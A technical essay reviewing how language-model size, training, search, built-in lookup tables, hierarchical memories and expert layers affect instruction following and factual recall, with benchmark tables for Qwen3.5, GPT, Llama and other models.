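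| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 91.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 95.0 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35 billion (3 billion active) | 91.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion (10 billion active) | 93.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion (17 billion active) | 92.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 671 billion | 79.1 | 39.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.9 | 70.0 |

IFEval no longer separates the Qwen3.5 models by size. Models from 4 to 397 billion parameters score within about 5 points of each other, and the 27-billion-parameter model scores highest. With 541 prompts, a score near 92% has a standard error of more than 1 point, so most of the differences could be chance.

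On IFBench, scores rise by 17 points between 4 and 27 billion parameters and then stop rising. Below 4 billion, they drop steeply. On MAXIFE, a test of instructions in many languages, Qwen reports a score of 60.6 for the model with 2 billion parameters and 39.2 for the one with 0.8 billion. The mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters did worse on IFBench than the dense model with 27 billion. This may mean that following instructions depends more on active parameters than on total parameters, which would be the opposite of factual recall, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

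VibeThinker shows how far training can shift these figures. It has fewer parameters than Qwen3.5-4B but scores 15 points higher on IFBench, about level with the largest Qwen3.5 model. It also scores nearly twice as high as DeepSeek R1, which is more than 200 times its size. In VibeThinker's last round of training, programs checked its responses for format, order, keywords and the number of items. IFEval and IFBench check much the same things, so the scores may overstate VibeThinker's ability compared with a model that had less practice of this kind.

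A small model can score 93% on IFEval while getting many of the facts wrong. The program that counts words in the ice-rink answer does not check who built the rink, so a model that invented a name would pass. A high score is also little evidence that a model can follow instructions that only a person or another model can judge, such as a request to be funny.

Even on checkable instructions, a high score can depend on the wording. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment in which Dong and colleagues presented each IFEval task in several versions, with new phrasing, altered constraints or distracting additions. A model got credit only if it passed every version. Scores fell by as much as 61.8% of their original value, and by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most robust model. Part of the drop comes from the stricter rule, since a model with an independent 95% chance on each of four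 versions would pass all four only 81% of the time. But the rule alone can't explain a fall of more than half for a model with a high original score.

IFEval prompts are also easy because they contain only a few instructions, which apply to a single response and rarely go against what the model would normally do. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) found that small models often ignore an instruction that conflicts with the usual way of doing a task. Xu and colleagues themselves say that VibeThinker's results do not mean it matches leading general-purpose models at following open-ended instructions.

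## Instructions that small models ignore or lose track of

IFEval and IFBench test instructions such as word limits and required phrases, which small models follow best because they rarely conflict with anything else the model has to do. Small models do much worse when an instruction goes against the usual way of doing a task. Models of every size have trouble with long lists of instructions and long conversations, and it is less clear how much a larger model helps there.

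### Instructions that go against habit

In July 2026, Farajidizaji and Raina gave Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters three familiar tasks but asked for something other than the usual answer. The models had to pick a wrong option in multiple-choice tests, label positive texts negative and negative texts positive, and give twice the correct answer to arithmetic problems. Each task had three sets of questions, and the team tried three wordings of each instruction.

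A model that picks a wrong option may have followed the instruction, or it may not have known the right answer. To tell these apart, the researchers also asked every question in the ordinary way and counted only those the model then got right:

failure rate = questions answered correctly under both instructions / questions answered correctly under the ordinary instruction.

Suppose a model gets eight of ten questions right when told to answer correctly. When told to pick a wrong option, it still gives the right answer to six of those eight, so its failure rate is 6/8, or 75%. The formula excludes the other two questions because a wrong answer there might only reflect a lack of knowledge.

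The table gives the failure rates on four of the nine question sets: RACE-M (reading comprehension), ARC-Challenge (school science), Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) and MultiArith (arithmetic problems).

| Model | RACE-M, correct when asked normally | RACE-M, failure rate | ARC-Challenge, failure rate | Rotten Tomatoes, failure rate | MultiArith, failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70.15% | 95.72% | 79.75% | 93.57% | 60.69% |
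| Qwen3.5-2B | 81.11% | 97.97% | 92.06% | 84.14% | 21.51% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.62% | 80.74% | 36.06% | 36.83% | 19.91% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.76% | 25.09% | 20.06% | 49.92% | 5.19% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.01% | 4.15% | 0.53% | 8.63% | 17.73% |

On RACE-M, the failure rate falls from 95.72% in the smallest model to 4.15% in the largest. The smallest model could answer questions about most of the passages correctly, but it almost never followed the reversed instruction. Even the 9-billion-parameter model follows the instruction less reliably than its score suggests, because a model that ignored the question and picked letters at random would have a failure rate of 25%. Only the largest model clearly did better than chance on RACE-M.

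A larger model sometimes fails more often than a smaller one. On both multiple-choice sets in the table, the 2-billion-parameter model did worse than the 0.8-billion-parameter one. On film reviews, the 9-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion-parameter one, probably because of how the instruction was worded. Its failure rate had a standard deviation of 37 points across the three wordings of the same instruction.

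MultiArith is the main exception. The largest model solved 97% of the problems when asked normally, but it failed to double the answer on about 31 of 175 problems, compared with about 7 of 141 for the 9-billion-parameter model. Its failure rate was more than three times as high, a difference too large to be an accident of a small test. The rates for the two smallest models mean much less, because each could solve fewer than 20 of the 180 problems in the first place.

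Farajidizaji and Raina also switched thinking off, and in the multiple-choice tests they looked only at which of the four letters the model gave the highest probability as its first token. The model therefore had to find the right answer and reject it before writing anything. With thinking on, a small model could write down the right answer and then choose another, which might reduce its failure rate considerably.

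### Hundreds of keywords at once

Companies that build products on language models often give them long lists of rules, so researchers have measured how many instructions a model can follow at once. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, introduced a test called IFScale, which asks a model to write a business report while following between 10 and 500 instructions. Each instruction names a word the report must include, such as "accountability". A program checks for each word, and the score is the share that appear.

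Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 20 models, included 68.9% of 500 words. The table gives the average over five runs for some of the other models.

| Model | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3 (high effort) | 100% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| o3 (medium effort) | 98.0% | 98.4% | 91.8% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
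| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 80.0% | 44.5% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 94.0% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 16.2% |
| o4-mini (medium effort) | 100% | 97.8% | 86.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 77.6% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |

Size seems to matter within a model family. OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of the three GPT-4.1 models, but "mini" and "nano" are presumably smaller, and they lose track of the words much earlier than the full model. All three do well with only ten words, so a short test would not show the difference. Size is a poor guide when comparing models from different families. Qwen3-235B is large, yet it did worse than GPT-4.1 mini, and GPT-4o ended up slightly below GPT-4.1 nano.

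Thinking helped some models but not others. More thinking effort raised o3's score on 500 words from 51.6% to 62.8%. Switching thinking on raised Claude Opus 4 from 44.6% to 52.1% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4 from 42.9% to 39.9%. Grok 3 reached 61.9% without thinking.

Some of the low scores at 500 keywords may come from models doing less work. o4-mini's response time rose from 12 seconds for 10 keywords to 436 seconds for 250, then dropped to 29 seconds for 500, where its accuracy collapsed. At 500 keywords, o3 wrote reports of only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword, which is harder than fitting the keywords into a longer report.

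Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, reran the original test in 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It first repeated the test on three of the old models and got similar results. Current models then scored 100% on lists of 500 words, so Arize built a vocabulary of 10,000 words to test longer lists. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words in a list of 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it began to miss words at about 750 and left out nearly half the words in a list of 2,000.

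Arize tested no small models, so the rerun doesn't show how much they have improved. The test also uses an unusually easy kind of instruction. Once a model has included a required word, it has met that requirement whatever it writes next, while a limit on the number of sentences applies until the response ends.

### A dozen instructions of different kinds

Even the strongest models fail much sooner when a prompt lists instructions of different types. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, combined up to 12 instructions, drawn from 36 types, in one prompt. For example, a model might have to write an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs without the letter "e". Programs checked every instruction, and a response passed only if it met all of them. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, but it passed less than half the time once there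 were seven instructions. Twelve of the models fell below half at three instructions or fewer.

Much of this decline comes from multiplying probabilities, as it does when an answer counts only if every token is right. If failures are independent, a model that follows each of ten instructions 90% of the time follows all ten only 35% of the time. At 95% per instruction, it follows all ten 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. A small difference between two models on single instructions therefore becomes a large difference on a long list.

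*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o followed single instructions, including required keywords (98%), forbidden keywords (95%), bullet points (88%), paragraph counts (87%) and sentence counts (73%). Multiplying these five rates gives a 52% chance of following all five instructions at once, if failures are independent.

Vasileva found that failures were indeed almost independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of instructions. But the instructions also became harder to follow individually as the list grew. Averaged over all the models, the share of instructions followed was close to

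72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1),

which gives 41% for eight instructions. The models met all eight 5.7% of the time. That is far more than 0.41^8, or 0.08%, probably because the average combines easy instructions with hard ones and strong models with weak ones.

When models were given several instructions at once, their success rate fell most on those they had to follow throughout the response. Models succeeded 98% to 100% of the time when asked only to write a set number of paragraphs or only to include a list of words. Across instruction lists of all lengths, they still included the required words 80% of the time but wrote the right number of paragraphs only 40% of the time. This helps explain why GPT-5.5 can include thousands of keywords but fail to follow seven mixed instructions.

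Of the two models in the test that differ mainly in size, the larger did only slightly better. Llama 3.1 405B met all the instructions in 12.4% of prompts and Llama 3.1 70B in 11.6%. The ranking of the other models depends partly on their output limits. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. All the models with a published size have at least 70 billion parameters, so these results can't show how much worse a small model would do.

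Telling models to plan before writing did not reliably help. Letting them revise a response, or taking the best of five attempts, helped them follow at most one or two more instructions. The improvement from taking the best of five was about two-fifths of what five independent attempts would have given, because the models tended to fail repeatedly on the same prompts.

All these success rates cover only combinations of instructions that a response could satisfy. Real lists often contain instructions that conflict, such as requests to be brief and to explain every step. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that such conflicts account for an important part of the decline in success as lists grow. They also found that repairing responses after the model had written them raised the share of instructions followed by up to 7 percentage points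 with two instructions and up to 4 with ten.

### Measuring a limit in rules

To express how many instructions a model can handle as a single number, Kutomanov used only one kind of rule, because an instruction to avoid commas and one to write a palindrome are not equally demanding. Each rule tells the model to replace a particular word with another wherever it occurs in a meaningless text. A model's instruction capacity is the number of these rules it can handle while still making a given share of the replacements correctly.

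For GPT-4o mini, the capacity was 37 to 38 rules at a share of 95%, based on 2,958 requests and 642,430 separate replacements. It fell to 18 or 19 when the rules applied to every word. Kutomanov measured only this model, so the result doesn't show how capacity depends on size. Running the same test on a model family such as Qwen3.5 would show whether capacity grows with the parameter count and whether it levels off.

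Following 95% of the rules is also much easier than following all of them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave models between 10 and 160 rules and varied the format and position of the list. According to Kutomanov's account of the results, almost no response from any of the five models followed all 80 rules when given that many, however the prompt presented them. The models could still have followed most of the rules, because a model that follows each of 80 rules 94% of the time, with independent failures, will follow all of them less than 1% of the time.

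### Long conversations

An instruction given at the start of a conversation may have to hold for hours. A model told to tutor by asking questions and never giving the answer, for example, is of little use if it starts giving answers after 50 exchanges. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested how long models keep up an assigned character. They used eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds.

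Six of the seven models were a smaller and a larger one from each of three families: Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron (8 and 49 billion). The seventh was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user interviewed the character in half the conversations, and in the rest asked for practical help, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon. Another model judged how well each response fitted the character's knowledge and style, and whether the response stepped out of the role.

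All three ratings fell as the conversations went on, and they fell faster when the user wanted practical help. The models stayed coherent but gradually returned to the way they answer when nobody has given them a character, a change known as persona drift. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished in-character responses from ordinary ones had fallen by 41%. Even the longest conversations were well within the amount of text each model can read, so exceeding that limit did not cause the drift.

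Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models drifted significantly less, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between model families and characters. But even the largest models they tested drifted and, like the smaller ones, did so faster when giving practical help. All the models followed other instructions less well when they had a character to maintain, though this effect was smaller in larger models. Because the study included only three pairs of open models, it is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its strength.

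Models also stop following simpler instructions as a conversation goes on. Kutomanov describes SEQUOR, a test in which models had to follow requirements such as style and length for 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with one requirement and by more than 38% with several. In another test, MMMT-IF, users added requirements at different points in a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the prompt raised the share that models followed by 22 points on average. The models could evidently meet many of the requirements they had missed, but did not find or use them among the earlier messages. Developers can repeat requirements in this way for a model of any size.

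### Larger models that do no better

Models do not get steadily better at following some very simple instructions as they get larger. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave multiple-choice questions to 20 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They labelled the options with letters, numbers or Roman numerals and told the models to respond with only the label. The table shows how often some of the models responded with only an allowed label, whether or not it was the right answer.

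| Model | Letters | Numbers | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 88.8% | 99.2% | 77.8% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 90.2% | 98.4% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 32.2% | 100% | 10.6% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 7.1% | 100% | 18.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 84.7% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 94.6% | 100% | 88.8% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 85.2% | 100% | 69.0% |

Almost every model could follow an instruction to answer with a number. With letters and Roman numerals, the Qwen models improved greatly between 3 and 7 billion parameters, but the largest did worse than the 32-billion-parameter model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model did far worse than the versions with 1 and 3 billion. In many of the failures, the models defaulted to a number when the instruction asked for a letter or a Roman numeral.

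The test was strict, and the conditions did not favour the largest models. It counted a response such as "A. Bladder" as a failure when the instruction asked for the letter alone. Lim and Lim rounded the parameters of every model to 4 bits, which may have harmed some models more than others. They also tested the largest models on only about 600 of the 12,000 questions, but the standard error for a sample of that size is about 2 percentage points at most, so sampling error can't explain the Llama result.

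The 70-billion-parameter Llama model could use the labels. With three worked examples in the prompt, its share of allowed responses rose from 32% to 68% for letters and from 11% to 83% for Roman numerals. But examples made no significant difference across all the models together, and some models did worse with them.

### False beliefs stated in the prompt

Larger models do not simply give more weight to whatever the prompt contains. In Du, Wastl and colleagues' *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), the prompt stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and the model then had to answer two questions: whether Paris is the capital, and whether London is. A model that answered no and then yes had adopted the belief. One that answered yes and then no had kept to the fact. The researchers used only facts that the model got right without the false statement,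 and calculated

context-following rate = C/(C + M),

where C is the number of cases in which the model adopted the belief and M the number in which it kept to the fact. If a model adopts 30 of 100 false beliefs, rejects 50 and contradicts itself on the rest, its rate is 30/80, or 37.5%.

The team expressed the beliefs in 19 ways, from hearsay to appeals to authority, and tested models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models adopted fewer of the beliefs. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters adopted nearly all of them. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 models showed no such trend and adopted the beliefs at a high rate at every size. The largest Qwen3 model uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, which makes that family harder to compare with the others.

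Du and colleagues suggest that larger models store facts more firmly and so give them up less easily, though they did not test this. Their result agrees with what Fouilhé and colleagues found when a prompt contradicted a memorised fact. This firmness makes a large model slower to accept a correction but also less likely to repeat a user's mistake.

These results are consistent with those of Farajidizaji and Raina, because a statement of belief is not an instruction. An ideal assistant would give a wrong answer when a user explicitly asks for one, and keep to the facts when a user is merely mistaken. Small models often gave the right answer when told to give a wrong one, and accepted false statements that nobody had told them to accept. Phrasing a belief as an order makes the distinction less clear, and models of all sizes taken together were more easily persuaded by sentences such as "Remember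 that London is the capital of France".

### Why size might help

One plausible reason is that a larger model does more computation for each token. To give the opposite of the usual answer without writing out any steps, a model has to work out the usual answer, reverse it, and suppress the response its training made most likely. A small model may have enough layers for the first step but not the rest. If so, the gap should shrink when the model can write out the steps. The results for o3 and Claude Opus 4 on IFScale fit this explanation, but the result for Claude Sonnet 4 does not, and none of these is a small model.

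Larger models may also be better at keeping similar pieces of information apart. Kutomanov describes a study by Wang and Sun in which models read a stream of changing values and had to report the latest value of each item. Accuracy fell as the number of outdated values grew. A model's size helped predict how well it handled them, but the maximum length of text it could read did not. Following one rule among dozens is a similar problem, because the model has to apply the right rule in the right place without applying the others.

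An advantage in following single instructions looks larger on long lists, because the success rates for each instruction multiply. Training can raise a model's success rate on single instructions by 7 points. A lead of that size, 97% against 90%, becomes a lead of 39 points in following all ten instructions on a list.

### How far training can close the gap

Models of the same size differ widely in how well they follow simple instructions, so much of this ability must come from training. Lim and Lim tested three successive versions of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Accuracy rose from 50% to 59% with numbers as labels, and from 8% to 45% with Roman numerals. The model's knowledge can hardly have improved enough to explain the gain with Roman numerals, so most of that gain must come from following the instruction more often. Greater size did not help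 Microsoft's Phi-3 models, whose versions with 3.8 and 14 billion parameters both scored about zero with letters and with Roman numerals.

Pyatkin and colleagues raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on IFBench by 19 points, using training that rewards the reliability needed to follow long lists of requirements. Similar training also helps large models. Kutomanov reports that reinforcement learning on complete lists of requirements raised the score of Llama 4 Maverick, a large model, by 6.7 points on a test of complex instructions. A small model with such training may therefore outperform a large one without it, but the gap remains when both are equally well trained.

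It is still unclear how training affects a model's ability to follow instructions that go against habit. Farajidizaji and Raina compared finished models without training any. The Qwen3.5 models they used share a design and a training recipe, so under that recipe the larger models probably fail less because of their size, but another recipe might change the size at which models start to comply. A fair test would train the 0.8- and 27-billion-parameter models on the same reversed tasks, then test them on reversals that neither had seen. If the small model did well only on the reversals it was trained on, it would have learned a few new habits rather than a general ability to override habits.

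## Search, added memory and expert layers as substitutes for size

Better training can teach a small model to follow more instructions, but it can't make the model store more facts than its parameters can hold. Search keeps the remaining facts in documents outside the model. An added memory puts them in a large table of parameters, from which the model reads a little at a time. Expert layers spread them over many blocks, of which the model runs only a few for each token. Only search lets the whole model be small, because memory tables and expert layers reduce the parameters used per token, but all of their parameters must still be trained and stored.

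### Where a small model's search goes wrong

A model that uses search reads the question and writes a query for what it needs to look up. A search engine returns several passages, and the model adds them, or a summary of them, to its text. It then writes another query or gives an answer. To say where a film's director was born, for example, it must first find out who the director is and then look up the birthplace, so a mistake in either step can make the answer wrong.

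Small models often fail by not searching at all. *Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on questions that take several searches. The small models searched less than the large ones, even though models that know less ought to search more. The 1.7-billion-parameter model searched 1.72 times per question, while the 32-billion-parameter model searched about three times. The small models made up answers or got the format of the search command wrong.

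Training the small model on the large one's successful searches helped only a little. The large model had skipped searches for facts it had memorized, and the small one learned to skip them too, without having memorized the facts. The team then kept only examples in which the large model looked everything up, and removed those containing phrases such as "I remember". The table gives scores for how closely the answers matched the correct ones.

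| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | Trained on ordinary searches | Trained to always search | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 47.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| Bamboogle | 50.6 | 53.2 | 70.6 | 73.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 39.8 | 44.1 | 58.5 | 69.9 |
| Frames | 15.2 | 16.7 | 25.2 | 36.6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 3.2 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 21.0 |

On HotpotQA and Bamboogle, the small model came within 3 points of a model 19 times its size. On BrowseComp-Plus, a harder research test, it scored less than half as much as the larger model. All its training questions came from HotpotQA, so training on harder searches might narrow that gap.

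The small model also did badly when each model answered from memory only the 10% of queries it was most confident about. On HotpotQA, the large model lost 0.6 points and the small one lost 15. Each question takes about 2.5 queries, so that 10% can affect a quarter of the questions, and a wrong answer early on misdirects the later searches.

To test whether the small model struggled more with finding information or with using it, Liu and colleagues gave it the evidence that the large model had found for 926 questions. Its accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 47.9% when it did its own searching, and they concluded that finding information was the main difficulty. The comparison probably overstates how well the small model uses evidence, because the large model had answered all 926 questions correctly and they were probably easier than average. Even so, the small model got about a quarter of them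 wrong when given the evidence.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reported much worse reading by models with 0.36 to 7 billion parameters, each given a passage that contained the exact words of the answer. With the passage, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it could not answer alone. The passage also made it get 42% of the questions it had answered correctly without help wrong.

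The 14.6% figure probably makes small models look worse than they are. Pandey took his passages from a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet 76% of the questions had a passage containing the answer's words. Many of those passages must have contained the words by coincidence. For example, a passage about any event in 1911 could contain the answer "1911". Refusals made up 24% of the models' failures, and some of them may have been the right response. The models were also older, with parameters rounded to 4 bits, and an answer in slightly different words counted as wrong.

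The lost answers are better evidence of a weakness, since a model that reads well would ignore an irrelevant passage. Telling a 3-billion-parameter model that it could rely on its own knowledge hardly helped. The score of Llama 3.1 8B, which Pandey ran without the rounding, fell from 24.0% to 17.5% when it was given search passages. Small models also tend to accept false statements in a prompt, so a bad search result can hurt their answers more than a large model's.

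### A mid-sized model that searches better than a large one

Training can fix much of this without adding facts. Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that the Japanese company built from the base version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Sakana continued the pre-training and did all the post-training itself, focusing on web research and long documents. The table compares the result with Nvidia's finished version of Nano and with Nemotron 3 Super, which is four times as large.

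| Test | Nemotron 3 Nano (30 billion) | Namazu Small (30 billion) | Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web search) | 29.3 | 73.5 | 36.1 |
| DeepSearchQA (web search) | 70.7 | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| FRAMES (web search) | 82.2 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| SealQA (web search) | 37.3 | 43.4 | 50.1 |
| HealthBench (web search) | 47.5 | 40.6 | 53.7 |
| SimpleQA Verified (no search) | 9.1 | 6.8 | 18.1 |
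| Japanese SimpleQA (no search) | 9.2 | 8.0 | 24.9 |

Namazu scored twice as high as the large model on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find facts that are hard to find on the web. On SimpleQA Verified, where it had to answer from memory, Namazu scored little more than a third as high as the large model and slightly lower than Nano, so the extra training improved its searching but not its recall.

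Namazu's lead over Super in web research comes largely from one test, BrowseComp. Namazu averages 59.9 across all nine web tests, and Super averages 54.6. Without BrowseComp, the averages are 58.2 and 56.9. These results show that training can outweigh a fourfold difference in size. They don't show that size is useless for search, because nobody has given Super the same training.

Namazu is also better at using what it finds. It scored 78.3 on FaithEval, which tests whether a model sticks to the text in its prompt, while Super scored 59.1 and Nano 51.2. The weakness Pandey found in small models may therefore be due as much to their training as to their size.

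### A lookup table inside the model

Search takes time and requires a collection of documents. An alternative is to build a lookup table into the model. Without one, a model has to work out what a familiar name means each time the name appears. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" first represents "Wales" as a country, then as part of a title, and only at the sixth layer as a particular person.

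Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University, replaces some of this work with a lookup. At each token, it takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters. Its vocabulary of about 99,000 tokens allows nearly 10 billion pairs and a million billion triples, too many for each to have its own row in a table. A fixed formula, called a hash, therefore turns each pair or triple into a row number. Unrelated phrases sometimes get the same row under one formula but rarely under several, so Engram uses eight formulas for each length, each with its own table, and joins the rows it finds.

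The rows contain numbers that the model learned in training, and they are the same whatever the passage is about. To check whether they fit the context, the model computes

α = σ(h · k/√d),

where h is its internal representation of the text so far, k is a vector computed from the rows, d is the length of both vectors, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model scales h and k to a standard size first. It then multiplies the retrieved information by α and adds it to its calculation, so a row that doesn't fit has little effect.

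Cheng and colleagues trained four models on the same 262 billion tokens, each with 3.8 billion active parameters. To make room for a 5.7-billion-parameter table, they removed 17 of the 72 experts the router could choose from in each layer. The last model's table has 18.5 billion parameters. PopQA tests facts about entities, many of them obscure, and BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

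| Test | Dense (4.1 billion) | Experts only (26.7 billion) | Experts and table (26.7 billion) | Experts and larger table (39.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |

At equal total size, the table helped more with reasoning than with trivia, adding 5 points on BBH but 1.9 on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA. The team suggests that with a table, the early layers no longer have to recognise names and stock phrases, which leaves more layers for everything else. The fifth layer of the model with a table resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the one without. A table seems to store obscure facts little better than the same number of parameters in experts.

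The finished model nevertheless relied on the table for facts. When the team switched the table off, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. Some of the loss probably occurred because the model had never run without the table and removing it disrupted processing, but that can hardly explain such a large difference between the two kinds of test.

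A table can't replace the rest of the model. Results were best when the table got 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive at each token. When it got much more than that, the model had too few experts left for work that depends on context.

Engram's main practical advantage is that its table can be kept in slower, cheaper memory. Experts all have to stay in fast memory, because the router picks them only when the calculation reaches their layer. Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the rows in advance. A 100-billion-parameter table stored this way slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by only 2.8%. The table still takes up 200 gigabytes, which is too much for phones and nearly all laptops.

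### Memory sorted by subject

Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) built a memory that the model loads once per question instead of once per token. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, they sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by subject, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and continued until they had four levels. A group can have its own block of parameters. A question about a chemical element might load one block for science, one for chemistry and one for metals.

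This lets a small model draw on a very large bank. Suppose the first three levels have 16, 16² and 16³ blocks, with sizes of 256, 64 and 16 units respectively. The model loads one block from each level, or 336 units in total. The bank contains 16 × 256 + 16² × 64 + 16³ × 16 = 86,016 units, 256 times as many. In practice, a model with 160 million parameters loaded 18 million parameters from a bank of 4.6 billion.

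A memory block changes only when the model trains on documents from that block's group, so unrelated text can't overwrite the facts stored there. Such overwriting is one reason ordinary models lose rare facts. For the elements that web pages mention least, adding a memory to a model with 1.4 billion parameters raised its accuracy on atomic numbers from 17% to 83%.

Adding a memory raised the 160-million-parameter model's score on tests of specific knowledge from 34.1% to 40.3%, about level with an ordinary 410-million-parameter model (40.9%). Longer training doesn't explain the gain. The 410-million-parameter model reached 45.9% with a memory, but only 41.1% when Pouransari and colleagues trained it on the same amount of text without one.

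The study also compared the memory with retrieval. Passages from Wikipedia raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's score from 46.9% to 49.2%, while a memory raised it to 52.4%. Retrieval increased computation by 70% because the model had to read the passages, while the memory increased it by about 10%. None of these models were instruction-tuned, which probably put retrieval at a disadvantage. The 410-million-parameter model scored 41.6% with retrieval, 44.5% with a memory and 45.7% with both.

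The saving disappears if one counts all the stored parameters. Together, the 160-million-parameter model and its bank have nearly 12 times as many parameters as the ordinary model they match. A phone could keep most of the bank in slow flash storage, but would still need enough space for it.

### Expert layers and what they help with

Expert layers are the most common of these methods in large models. At each layer, the router computes a score for every expert from the model's internal representation of the token. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and weights expert i by

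g_i = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j),

where s_i is the expert's score and the sum runs over the chosen experts. If the router picks two experts with scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer adds up their outputs in those proportions.

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) used two artificial tasks to test what extra experts improve. In the first, models memorised phone books of invented names and numbers. The largest phone book a model could recall with at least 90% accuracy depended on its total parameters, however few were active. In the second, models had to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50 points. The number of active parameters mattered for this task, and extra experts helped little.

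A phone book is easy to divide among experts, because each expert can store some of the entries and the router only has to pick the right expert. Finding a path through a graph means combining many connections at once, and the model's width limits how much it can combine. Jelassi and colleagues proved that, for some graph problems, a single-layer model needs a minimum width no matter how many experts it has.

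The same pattern appeared in models trained on about 65 billion tokens of real text. Scores on world knowledge followed the total parameter count, but in mathematics and common-sense reasoning, dense models did better than mixture-of-experts models of the same total size. In much larger models, the total count also predicts recall better than the active count does.

Extra experts can make reasoning worse. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, accuracy on TriviaQA kept rising, but accuracy on GSM8K sometimes fell after a certain point, even though pre-training loss was still improving. The pattern remained after reinforcement learning and when the models had extra attempts at each problem.

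Reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens. If the same ratio holds at 15 trillion tokens, the best size would be about 750 billion parameters, so the decline may not affect many current models.

Experts can still improve reasoning as well as recall when the amount of arithmetic per token is held fixed. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, the model with experts scored 23 points higher on GSM8K and 16 points higher on TriviaQA than the dense model with the same number of active parameters. If storage is held fixed instead, a dense model recalls about as much as one with experts and reasons better, but it needs more arithmetic per token.

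### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, proposes a "cognitive core", a model of a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopaedic knowledge for capability and looks up the facts it lacks. The hypothesis behind VibeThinker-3B similarly separates reasoning from knowledge.

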